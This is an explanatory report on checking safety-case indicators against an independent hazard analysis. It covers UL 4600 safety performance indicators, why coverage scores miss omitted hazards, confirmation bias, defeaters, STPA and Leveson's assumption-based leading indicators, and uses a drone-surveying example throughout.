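# Checking safety-case indicators against an independent hazard analysis

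## Safety arguments, field indicators and the limit of a coverage score

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines it in much the same way. A safety case for a driverless truck on a motorway therefore doesn't cover the same truck in a village. Most of a safety case is written before the system has seen much real use, so operators keep checking it once the system is in service. They choose things to measure, which engineers call indicators, and watch whether the measurements still fit the argument.

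One way to pick indicators is to go through the safety argument claim by claim and ask how each claim could turn out false in the field. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) derives monitoring requirements from the safety argument in this way. Every indicator then has a reason for existing. But if nobody thought of a hazard when writing the argument, the argument has no claim about it, and the method produces no indicator for it. An operator can therefore monitor every claim and still miss a hazard that eventually hurts somebody. The remedy examined here is to compare the argument and its indicators with a list of hazards and controls compiled independently of the argument.

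### A fragment of an argument

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues wrote a safety case for a small drone, and their paper *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes one of its requirements: "The battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight." This is a claim, a statement that its author asserts and that is either true or false. Suppose a surveying firm flies the drone over building sites to photograph roofs.

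The firm needs evidence for the claim, such as logs of fifty test flights in which the battery lasted. It also needs assumptions. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets out a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as boxes and arrows, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". For example, the firm might assume, without supporting it in the argument, that wind on its sites stays below 10 metres per second. If that assumption is wrong, the test flights are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem.

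A defeater is a stated reason why some part of the argument might fail. Gohar and colleagues attach the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated" to the battery claim. It concerns the reading that everyone relies on to judge the battery, not the battery itself.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. For example, a drone without power in the air is a hazard because it can injure someone standing underneath. A cause is anything that brings about the hazard, such as a cold battery pack that delivers less than its rated charge. A control is any measure that prevents the hazard or limits the harm, such as software that turns the drone home at 30% charge or a rule that the pilot checks the pack before take-off.

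The battery claim is in the argument only because someone had already put loss of power on a list of hazards. The SCSC standard illustrates this structure with an argument that proceeds by eliminating every hazard. The argument includes the list of identified hazards as context and the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". Everything below that point depends on the list. The notation provides a good place to record the assumption but no way to test it. SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true.

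### From a claim to an indicator

The best-developed rules for indicators of this kind come from UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The standard requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, announced an edition that extended its scope to automated trucks.

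The standard at first defined SPIs only as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman, its original author, found that people applied the term to whatever they happened to be measuring, such as how smoothly a car takes a corner. Koopman and Kane (2021) therefore proposed a narrower definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, in which an SPI is a measurement, backed by evidence, that people compare with a set limit to check whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) both cite essentially this definition as UL 4600's own.

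The definition requires the metric to come from measurement, so a calculated failure rate does not qualify. The threshold determines whether the measured value is acceptable. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects, which nobody can call good or bad without knowing what the vehicle's other sensors detect. The SPI must also be linked to a claim, so if the SPI is false, the claim is false, and somebody has to repair the vehicle, the argument or both.

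For the drone, the firm starts from the claim that the charge is sufficient and asks what it would see in service if the claim were false. Drones would land with nearly empty batteries long before any fell. The firm can therefore record the charge at landing and count flights that end below 20%. It must then decide how many such flights it can tolerate before it gives up the claim, say one in 200. Assumptions and defeaters yield indicators in the same way. The firm needs a wind gauge to check the wind assumption, and it has to test packs on a bench to compare the true charge with the displayed one for the defeater about calibration.

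Herd and Heinemann work through a derivation with real numbers, using a claim about software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. For service, they define a monitor that computes, for each camera frame, the share of cones within a set distance that the software missed, and records a violation when that share exceeds a threshold. They ran the monitor in a driving simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. A car on a real road doesn't have this information, so an operator would need a second sensor, or people to label the footage afterwards, to compute the same indicator.

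Indicators also differ in when they change. A lagging indicator counts things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions. A leading indicator changes before something goes wrong, as the count of nearly empty landings should. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

### Ten out of ten

Suppose the surveying firm has listed ten elements of its argument and found an indicator for each. The thresholds in the table are invented, but an operator might show an auditor a table like this.

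| | Kind | Element of the argument | Indicator and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard | Drone loses power above people | Power losses in flight: none |
| 2 | Claim | Charge is sufficient to complete the flight | Landings below 20% charge: at most 1 in 200 |
| 3 | Claim | Packs keep their rated capacity | Capacity at monthly bench test: at least 85% of rating |
| 4 | Assumption | Wind stays below 10 m/s | Flight minutes above 10 m/s: at most 1% |
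| 5 | Assumption | The hazard list is complete | Logged incidents that match no listed hazard: none |
| 6 | Cause | A cold pack delivers less charge | Take-offs with a pack below 10°C: none |
| 7 | Defeater | Battery monitor is uncalibrated | Displayed minus true charge: at most 3 points |
| 8 | Defeater | Pilot miscalculates the flight time | Flights over 3 minutes longer than planned: at most 2% |
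| 9 | Control | Pilot checks the pack before take-off | Flights with a logged check: at least 99% |
| 10 | Control | Drone turns home at 30% charge | Monthly tests in which it does so: all |

The obvious summary of such a table is a coverage score:

**coverage score = elements of the argument with at least one indicator ÷ elements of the argument**

Here that is 10/10, or 100%.

Suppose that the crew charges the packs overnight in a cabin on the site. One pack, which was knocked on landing, overheats on the charger and the cabin burns down. The safety argument was about flying, and nobody had listed a charging fire as a hazard. The coverage score the evening before was 100%, and it would also have been 100% if charging had been harmless.

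The same holds for any number of missing elements. If the argument contains n elements, all with indicators, and omits k others, the score is n/n = 1, whatever the value of k. The share of the full list with indicators is n/(n + k). With n = 10, that share is 91% if only the charging fire is missing and 50% if ten elements are missing. The firm cannot tell these cases apart from the score, because the score does not depend on k.

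The score can also move the wrong way. If the firm learns about charging fires and adds the hazard to its argument before it has an indicator for it, coverage falls from 100% to 91%. A firm with indicators for nine of its ten elements can delete the tenth and report 100%. A firm at 8 out of 10 can split one well-monitored claim into five smaller ones, each with its own indicator, and raise its score to 12 out of 14, or 86%, without learning anything new about its drone.

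The indicator in row 5 gives a little evidence about whether the hazard list is complete. If the firm makes 1,000 independent flights and logs no incident outside the list, it can say with 95% confidence that such incidents happen on fewer than about 3 flights in 1,000. But that evidence comes from the flight record, and the coverage score would be the same after one flight as after a thousand. The indicator also stays at zero until an incident outside the list, such as a cabin fire, has happened.

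A run of good readings can even make a system look safer than it is. In Herd and Heinemann's method, each window of observations without violations raises the calculated confidence in a claim, each violation lowers it at once, and these changes carry upward through the argument. That is sensible for the claims the argument contains. But unless the analyst reserves some doubt for the step from "we dealt with each listed hazard" to "the system is safe", months of battery data without violations will raise confidence in the safety of the whole operation, including the chargers.

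### Omissions and gaps

Monitoring gaps and argument omissions are easy to confuse. A monitoring gap is an element of the argument that has no indicator. If the firm stopped bench-testing its packs, rows 3 and 7 would have nothing in the right-hand column, and anyone reading the table could see it. An argument omission is a hazard, cause or control that is missing from the argument. The charging fire, for example, has no row, so a reader can't discover the omission from the table alone. It would take a list from another source, or an actual fire, to reveal it.

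Ratiu and colleagues point out that safety cases are too large to attach an SPI to every claim, so real scores fall short of 100% and engineers have to choose which gaps to accept. They also describe a weakness distinct from gaps and omissions, in which a claim is false but its indicator still reads true. Row 2 could have this problem. If the battery monitor reads 15 points too high, a drone that lands with 10% charge shows 25%, and the count of nearly empty landings stays misleadingly low. Row 7 would catch the error if somebody does the bench tests.

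An omission also takes more work to repair than a gap, which the firm can close by adding an indicator to a claim it already has. The firm has no claim about the charging fire, so under the UL 4600 definition it cannot write an SPI for it until it has extended the argument. Koopman and Kane even write that whatever is outside the safety case is "by definition not related to safety". This is defensible as a bookkeeping rule, because it obliges a company to bring everything relevant into the case. They plainly don't intend it as a description of the world, which would be false, since in the same post they give the chance that a safety case is missing something as a reason for having SPIs.

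Omissions can result from the scope of the exercise rather than from carelessness. The standards institute ANSI lists UL 4600 as excluding how much human operators add to or reduce risk by driving or supervising the vehicle. A company that relies on remote supervisors could therefore follow the standard faithfully and still need another source to identify the hazards of remote supervision.

### Outside lists, and what evidence could show that they help

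Several kinds of list could serve that purpose. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, lists the commands that would be dangerous if a controller gave, withheld or mistimed them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed assumption-based leading indicators, which are warning signs attached to a list of the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. A bow-tie barrier register lists the measures meant to prevent an unwanted event and those meant to prevent or limit its consequences. Norwegian offshore barrier management adds each barrier's required performance and current condition to such a list.

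Any of these lists can be incomplete too. If the firm compares its table with one of them and finds a missing hazard, it has found a definite gap. Otherwise it knows only that the two lists agree, which is weak evidence that the table is complete when the same three engineers wrote both. An outside list counts as an independent reference only if its authors did not derive it from the safety argument.

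Whether the comparison is worth the trouble is an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it. Theory can establish that an omission is possible and that a given method covers areas an argument might not, but not how often the method finds anything. Operating data can show how often known barriers fail or deteriorate, though only for things that somebody had already decided to record. Testing two methods on the same system shows directly whether one finds hazards that the other missed, but not whether those hazards would ever have hurt anyone. Accident investigations start from actual harm, which investigators can often trace to a hazard that nobody had listed or a measurement that nobody took. Because investigators study failures, however, their reports don't show how many equally incomplete arguments never led to an accident.

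The few cases from AI developers can show whether anyone has tried such a comparison on a frontier model and what happened when monitoring missed something, but much of the record comes from the developers themselves. The practice is also young. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists agreement on trusted data pipelines for live safety indicators among the things that frontier-scale safety cases will still need.

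## Whether a safety argument can reveal its own omissions

People who write a safety case have to show that a system is safe, and Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, thinks this distorts what they find. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) reserves the term "safety case" for "an argument for why the system is safe", and people who set out to write one tend to look for reasons why it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to pay more attention to information that supports one's view than to information that conflicts with it. If somebody questions the surveying firm's claim that its batteries last the flight, the firm will probably fly another ten test flights, but it has no reason to look at the cabin where the packs charge.

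*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites Leveson's criticism alongside that of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 and found that its safety case "missed the key dangers". Few specialists deny that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, but count confirmation bias among the credible ones. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Even Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for the British government in the 1990s, accepts the point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, though he attacks much else in Leveson's paper. For example, he finds no data to support her statement that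 industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

The disagreement is mostly about the remedy. Wilkinson relies on a regulator with the skill and standing to challenge the case. Leveson worries that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, according to a summary the safety researcher Andrew Rae posted on the System Safety mailing list in 2014. In the same discussion, Leveson (2014) argued that a prescribed process avoids this bias because nobody can select what the regulator sees. Ladkin (2014) asked why the bias, if it is such a big problem, doesn't affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf.

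Leveson could answer that those engineers do follow a prescribed process, but she claims too much for such processes. A process can require the surveying firm to list its hazards, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) makes the more careful claim that a structured method weakens people's biases but nothing eliminates them.

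Some evidence also suggests that writing a safety case reveals hazards. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety-case rules had improved hazard identification. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. The review dealt with perceived benefits, so it is better evidence of what companies believed than of how many hazards they found. It does suggest that a company with no systematic analysis can learn a lot from writing its first safety case.

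### Searching for defeaters

One way to counter the bias is to have authors look for reasons a claim might be false, known as defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out in 2013, authors write down these defeaters and gain confidence in the claim only as they eliminate them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires the argument to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that its authors have searched thoroughly enough to be sure no new information would overturn it.

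For the drone, an author would take the claim that the charge is sufficient and add "unless...". If the answer is "unless the pack is cold", the author can look for evidence that cold packs still deliver enough, change the operation so that packs stay warm, or leave the defeater in the case as an open doubt for reviewers to see.

This is a good reply to Leveson. Confirmation bias affects where people look, and an author whose task is to break the argument will look elsewhere. Assurance 2.0 also requires authors who split a claim into smaller ones to justify the belief that the smaller claims are enough. An author who argues that the drone is safe because the firm has dealt with each listed hazard must therefore defend the assumption that the list is complete, which opens that assumption to challenge, at least on paper.

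It is unclear whether authors can successfully attack their own safety argument. The taxonomy that Gohar and colleagues published in 2025 is a useful test because it sorts defeaters that people have actually written down into seven categories. The examples below come from their paper, while the right-hand column gives this report's judgment of what each type of search could add to an argument.

| Category | Example | What the search can add |
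|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | "The battery works if it works correctly" offered as a reason | A flaw in the reasoning |
| Context | The battery comes loose in flight | A missing cause |
| Validity of evidence | Wind tests left out turbulence | A doubt about the evidence |
| Requirements | Diagnostics don't check the communications system | A missing control |
| Structure | The ground station has no backup transmitter | A missing control |
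| Adversary | Somebody jams the communications | A missing cause |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses obstacle detection | A reminder that something may be missing |

A firm that worked through these categories of defeater would therefore probably find causes and controls that its argument lacks. But each search starts from a goal that somebody has already stated, such as adequate battery charge or control from the ground station. Adding "unless" to such a goal can help the firm find a missing cause or control that bears on it, but is much less likely to reveal a missing hazard that affects none of the stated goals.

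The charging fire is a hazard of this kind. An author might well write "unless a hard landing has damaged the pack" under the battery claim, which comes close to identifying the fire. But because the author is looking for ways the claim could be false, they would naturally conclude that a damaged pack may cut a flight short, and the firm would add a capacity test. The pack could still burn on the charger overnight, and the claim about flight would still be true.

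The top-level claim helps reveal an omitted hazard only if it is broad enough for that hazard to make it false. Gohar and colleagues are building a safety case for a system that authorises drone flights. Its main claim is that the drone "can safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions". A cabin fire at 3 a.m. doesn't make that claim false either. If the firm instead claims that its whole operation is safe, the fire is a defeater. But then asking "unless what?" gives the author no more guidance than asking "what could hurt somebody here?", which is ordinary hazard identification.

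Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy does cover such cases, as "ontological" defeaters, or unknown unknowns, within its uncertainty category. The charging fire belongs there, but reading "unforeseen phenomenon" doesn't help an author think of a charger. The most useful defeater here is probably "unless the hazard list is incomplete". An author can't rule that out by re-reading the argument, so a conscientious one has to check the hazard list against one from an outside source.

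Gohar and colleagues based their categories on a small sample. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024, kept those that contained defeaters, added their own arguments about drones, and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Many of the partial safety cases they found mentioned no defeaters. They warn that published examples may reinforce familiar patterns and that sticking to fixed categories may make practitioners less inventive. They leave tests with users to future work, so nobody yet knows how many omissions the taxonomy helps people find.

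A tally of eliminated defeaters wouldn't settle the matter either, since it would have the same weakness as the coverage score.

### Four parts of independence

How much an outside analysis helps depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the safety argument. Suppose each misses one hazard in five. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of hazards escape both, but if they miss exactly the same hazards, 20% do, and the outside analysis reveals none of the argument's omissions.

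Two analyses can share a weakness, just as redundant hardware can. The blowout preventer at the Macondo well, where the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, had redundant ways of controlling a blowout, but according to Leveson, they could all fail from a common cause. In analyses, a shared weakness can come from at least four sources: the analysts, the documents they read, their model of how accidents happen and the interests of whoever is paying.

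The most obvious overlap between a safety case and a hazard analysis is that the same people may write both. Leveson lists several habits that make people stop searching for causes early. They judge an event by how easily they can recall something like it, often stop looking once they have one explanation, and may assume an event can't happen if they can't think of a scenario for it. Three engineers who have flown drones for years without seeing a battery pack catch fire are likely to leave that hazard out of both documents.

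New analysts can make a real difference. Leveson cites comparisons in which different groups assessed the same system and calculated very different accident frequencies. Disagreeing about how often an event would happen isn't quite the same as disagreeing about which events are possible, but the comparisons show how much depends on who does the work. New analysts help less if they read the safety argument first, because they may adopt its authors' mindset, as a regulator may. It is better for them to write their own list of hazards before reading it.

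Different people can still read the same documents. If the drone's operations manual begins with "remove the pack from the charger", two good teams may both begin their analysis there. Leveson gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had assumed that two rubber seals in each booster joint would back each other up. Tests disproved this many years before the fatal launch in 1986, but nobody recorded the change in the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision. Ten separate teams relying on that database would all have made the same mistake.

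This overlap is hard to avoid when outsiders don't have access to the system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI deployment and compared the result with a published sketch of a safety case, which was also his source for the description of the deployment. He still found causes that the sketch hadn't made explicit, but the exercise could hardly reveal parts of a real deployment that the sketch had left out. The surveying firm can do better by sending somebody to spend a day and a night on site.

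Analysts also bring an accident model, a general idea of how accidents happen. Leveson argues that everyone has one, whether or not they know it, and that it determines the causes they look for. Many established techniques treat accidents as chains of failures. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways each part can fail and works forwards. Two teams, each using one of these techniques, could both overlook an accident in which every part works as designed. Suppose the site manager moves take-off to 6 a.m. The rules require the crew to start with full packs, so they charge them overnight in the only room with a socket. A search for failures could find the damaged pack but miss the schedule that put it beside sleeping people, because the schedule isn't a failure.

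STPA treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. Leveson presents it as more comprehensive, but she invented it, so her judgement shouldn't settle the matter. Analysts derive unsafe commands from a diagram of who controls what, so the analysis yields no commands for anything missing from the diagram. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and a list of hazards that happened to include a release of dangerous materials from a nuclear power plant. None of the 50 unsafe commands it produced concerned the power plant. That was the right result for aircraft brakes, but the analysis could miss a real hazard outside the diagram in the same way.

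Two analyses may also both exclude any hazard that seems too unlikely, in which case both depend on the same kind of estimate, which can be far too low. Leveson reports that Boeing assumed problems with the 787's lithium-ion batteries would occur once in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

Finally, an organisation has an interest in the answer. Leveson describes "defensive avoidance", in which people rationalise away a topic that is stressful or conflicts with pressing goals. If overnight charging lets the firm fly an extra roof each morning, all its teams have a reason not to look closely at the cabin. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.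 Hiring a consultant may not help much if the firm writes the brief and limits it to "flight operations". Wilkinson's answer is an outside regulator, and he notes that British and Australian offshore regulators have seemed to enjoy higher status and pay than American ones.

Few operators can make all four parts different. They can at least record which parts differed, because agreement between two lists means little if the lists have the same origin.

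### When STPA supplies the argument

Building a safety argument from a hazard analysis is a good use of the analysis, but it can cost the analysis its independence. Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024) describe a method that Mylius summarises in an appendix. Engineers first build a formal model of the system and use it for an STPA. They then build the safety argument from the results, so that an element of the STPA informs each claim.

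Mylius works out a similar pattern for AI systems. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context. It is supported by claims that each unacceptable loss has been prevented, and these are supported by claims that the hazards behind each loss have been prevented. The next levels cover the control actions that keep each hazard in check, the ways those actions could become unsafe, and the scenarios that could make them so. The lowest level is evidence that the necessary safeguards are in place.

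The main gain is traceability. If an incident disproves an assumption in the STPA, engineers can follow the links to the claims that need revision. Without the links, they would have to search by hand and might miss one. Mylius adds that the pattern can build confidence that the safety case has not missed any causal factors. That is true only to the extent that the STPA hasn't missed any, because a factor left out of the STPA, such as the charger, will also be missing from the safety argument.

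Mylius also recommends STPA for checking the coverage of existing safety cases. Both uses are sensible, but the same STPA can't serve for both. The check looks for items in the STPA that are missing from the argument. If a company has copied every item from its STPA into the argument, the check will find no omissions, however many hazards the STPA itself lacks. The comparison can still catch copying errors, which is worth doing in a large project. But if the company then reported that "an STPA found no omissions in our safety case", the statement would be true but give readers almost no information.

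The same applies to other techniques. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) offers a pattern for building arguments from fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Its example is a train door controller, and one hazardous event is the train departing with its doors open. A fault tree shows that this could happen if an optical sensor and additional infrared sensors all fail, so the argument includes a claim about more robust sensors. The example uses only fault trees and FMEA, so an STPA of the doors, which has a different accident model, could still serve as an outside check if somebody else did it and didn't work only from the same drawings.

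Gleirscher and Carlan tried the pattern with 18 master's students in six groups, and four of the groups could use it directly to turn their analyses into arguments. This is modest evidence that people can use the pattern, but the trial didn't test whether the arguments were complete.

An operator can write the safety argument and the STPA separately, compare them, and record the differences before merging them. The record remains as evidence about the version that the operator checked. After the merger, the STPA can no longer serve as an independent reference for that argument, so the next check needs a different source, such as a barrier register or an STPA by a new team.

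### Language models as a shared analyst

Language models raise the same problem less visibly, because one model can help draft both the safety argument and the hazard analysis. Using a model is attractive because hazard analysis can involve a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can require 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which are accounts of how a hazard or an unsafe command could arise. For Mylius, one advantage of systematic methods is that language models can take over part of this work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also hope that a model will avoid the engineer's confirmation bias.

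Their own measurements are encouraging but have weaknesses. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the diagram of the aircraft brakes and a list of losses and hazards from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA rated 39 of the control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful. But 22 of the scenarios concerned hazards of other systems, because the list mixed examples from several parts of the handbook. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators accepted all 22, although under the study's criteria a scenario is incorrect if it doesn't pertain to the system. This makes the 98% hard to take at face value. The model may also have seen the handbook in training, since it is public.

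Earlier results were worse. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Diemert and Weber found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct, and that another team found about half correct. Qi and colleagues (2025) judged the results unreliable without human intervention. Later models may well do better than GPT-4o, but all these figures describe the quality of what a model wrote and don't measure what it omitted. In this experiment, people had also supplied the hazards and the diagram, so any gaps in them carried over into the model's output.

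A smaller test in the same study addresses the question more directly. The model had to decide which of 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five example systems belonged together. It found every link in the handbook and proposed some others, at least one of which the handbook's authors had plainly overlooked. The handbook listed unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation as a hazard and injury to "a patient or nonpatient" as a loss, but didn't connect the two. So a model can find a link that experts missed, at least when the hazard and the loss are both already listed.

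No experiment here measured how often a model omits the same hazard from both an argument and an analysis of the same system, which an operator would need to know. Some overlap is likely. If the surveying firm uses one model for both documents, a hazard the model tends to overlook may be missing from both. If the firm also pastes the same manual into both prompts, both documents may omit hazards that the manual leaves out. A model from another company may help, but the two models were probably trained on much of the same public text, so both could miss a hazard that engineers rarely write about.

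Some precautions take little effort. The firm can keep the safety argument out of the prompt for the hazard analysis, have people visit the site and write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, and record which model it used for each document. Mylius cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that engineers should treat model-written safety arguments as experimental until further research shows that they are valid. The same caution seems reasonable when a model's comparison of the two documents shows no omissions.

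## STPA and assumption-based leading indicators

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to keep its descent engines running until it reached the ground and then stop them at once. Sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The legs also normally produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software engineers had decided to start the landing software early to even out the load on the processor. The software was therefore already running when the false signals arrived, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

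Leveson and Thomas (2018) discuss this loss in their *STPA Handbook* as a case where it is hard to name a component that failed. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its requirements. Leveson designed her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), to cover such cases. In STAMP, an accident happens when the parts of a system, including its people and managers, together violate a safety constraint, which is a condition that has to hold for the system to stay safe. For the lander, one constraint was that the engines run until the craft is on the ground. The model covers component failures as well as other causes, such as working parts that interact badly.

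Engineers who analyse a system part by part assume that each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole. This works for an aircraft's weight, which they can find by weighing the pieces and adding up the results. It works less well for safety, which depends on how the parts interact. For example, a false signal from a landing leg matters only if the software is reading the signal at the time.

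The handbook's claim that part-by-part analysis cannot identify such causes seems too strong. An engineer doing a failure mode and effects analysis could have written "leg sensor reports touchdown in flight" and asked what would follow. But a search for failures could easily skip a signal that engineers regarded as normal. STPA, which builds on STAMP, has a step for asking how a controller could act on wrong information, whether or not anything has failed.

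### Losses, hazards and who controls what

An STPA starts with a list of losses, which can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable. The choice of losses affects every later step. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) uses the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, and counts unrelieved pain as a loss alongside death and injury. Both overdoses and underdoses are then hazards, but an analyst who counted only injuries might have left out underdoses.

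The analyst then describes each hazard as a state of the whole system, such as "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". Listing "brake failure" at this stage would be a mistake, because it would direct attention to the brakes when the aircraft could also hit something by accelerating or turning. The hazard must also be something the designers can influence, so an aircraft's exposure to a storm counts but the storm itself doesn't. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, partly because omissions are harder to notice in a long list. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the aircraft must keep a safe distance from objects on the ground.

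The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. In the handbook's main example, the flight crew is at the top, a brake control unit is below it and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. Downward arrows stand for control actions, such as the command to brake, and upward arrows for feedback, such as wheel speed. The downward arrows show which commands a controller can give, whether or not they are obeyed.

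The analyst assigns responsibilities to each controller and uses them to work out what feedback it needs. The brake unit has to pulse the brakes when the aircraft skids, so it needs information about skids, which wheel speeds can provide. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw straight away, such as a controller that has no way of knowing when to carry out a responsibility.

The diagram can include people and organisations as well as machines. Thomas draws one for an autonomous vehicle in testing, with boxes for safety drivers, trainers, test planners, engineers and programme managers. UL 4600 leaves out the safety drivers' effect on risk, so an STPA could reveal omissions in an argument that follows the standard.

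### Unsafe control actions and the scenarios behind them

The analyst now takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action. The examples below are based on those that Leveson and Thomas give for an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | No braking after landing, although the system is armed |
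| The controller gives the command when it is dangerous | Braking during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry needs a link to at least one hazard and a context, since braking is correct after landing but wrong during take-off. The handbook calls the four types "provably complete". This is plausible because a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the completeness covers only the ways in which one command can be unsafe, so it doesn't guarantee that the analyst has listed every command.

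Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if the system has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may fail or prove too weak. For example, an aircraft may have a second braking system that bypasses the control unit. The list is therefore useful for checking a safety argument, which might rely on the second system to dismiss concerns about the first.

The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not work. For example, the brake unit may send the right command, but the aircraft doesn't slow down because its wheels are sliding on a film of water. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors, such as "sensor failure", because a list hides how factors combine.

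Many scenarios involve the process model, which is the controller's picture of the system it controls. A pilot's process model is a mental model, while software's consists of stored values and rules for updating them. Thomas calls both "beliefs", though stored values can be wrong without being beliefs in the ordinary sense. The process model can be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets correct feedback.

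In one of the handbook's scenarios, the anti-skid system briefly brings a wheel's measured speed to zero while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. The sensor reports the speed correctly, but the brake unit classifies the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. The rule for turning wheel speed into "stopped" or "moving" is wrong, even though nothing has broken.

A person's understanding of a situation can also conflict with the information a machine acts on. In 2012, a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate. The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, therefore wouldn't deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power, which made the aircraft accelerate instead of slowing down. It eventually hit a highway embankment.

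Indicators are a form of feedback too. A manager who sees only the number of completed flights may think the crews still inspect their batteries, just as the Tupolev's pilots thought the reversers would deploy. Leveson's work on indicators is about finding such assumptions and arranging for someone to check them.

### Turning assumptions into indicators

Companies have long looked for a few warning signs, such as a maintenance backlog, that would work in any plant. Leveson (2013), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, argued that decades of this work had produced little progress. She also thought people couldn't heed "weak signals" in general, because there are always many signals that don't precede an accident. Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. Leveson reports that the space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month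 just before the loss of Columbia, and that none helped predict it.

Leveson instead proposes starting from the assumptions made by the engineers of a particular system. She credits the idea to RAND, an American research organisation that developed assumption-based planning in the late 1980s to help the US Army with medium- and long-term plans. Planners using this approach ask what must be true for a plan to work and look for signs that it is ceasing to be true. Leveson applies this to safety, defining a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed, has become dangerously weak or is changing.

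Such an assumption need not appear in a safety case. Engineers may have relied on it without saying so, or managers may have relied on it without knowing. Leveson sorts these assumptions into six classes, and the table illustrates them with invented examples from the surveying firm.

| Assumptions about | What the surveying firm might assume |
|---|---|
| Hazards and their causes | A battery pack is dangerous only in flight |
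| How well controls work | Turning home at 30% charge leaves enough to land |
| How people will use the system, and where | Pilots don't override the automatic return |
| How engineers develop the system | The supplier tests every software update |
| The organisation that keeps the system safe | Somebody reads the crews' damage reports |
| The vulnerability or severity of a risk | A pack fire couldn't hurt anybody |

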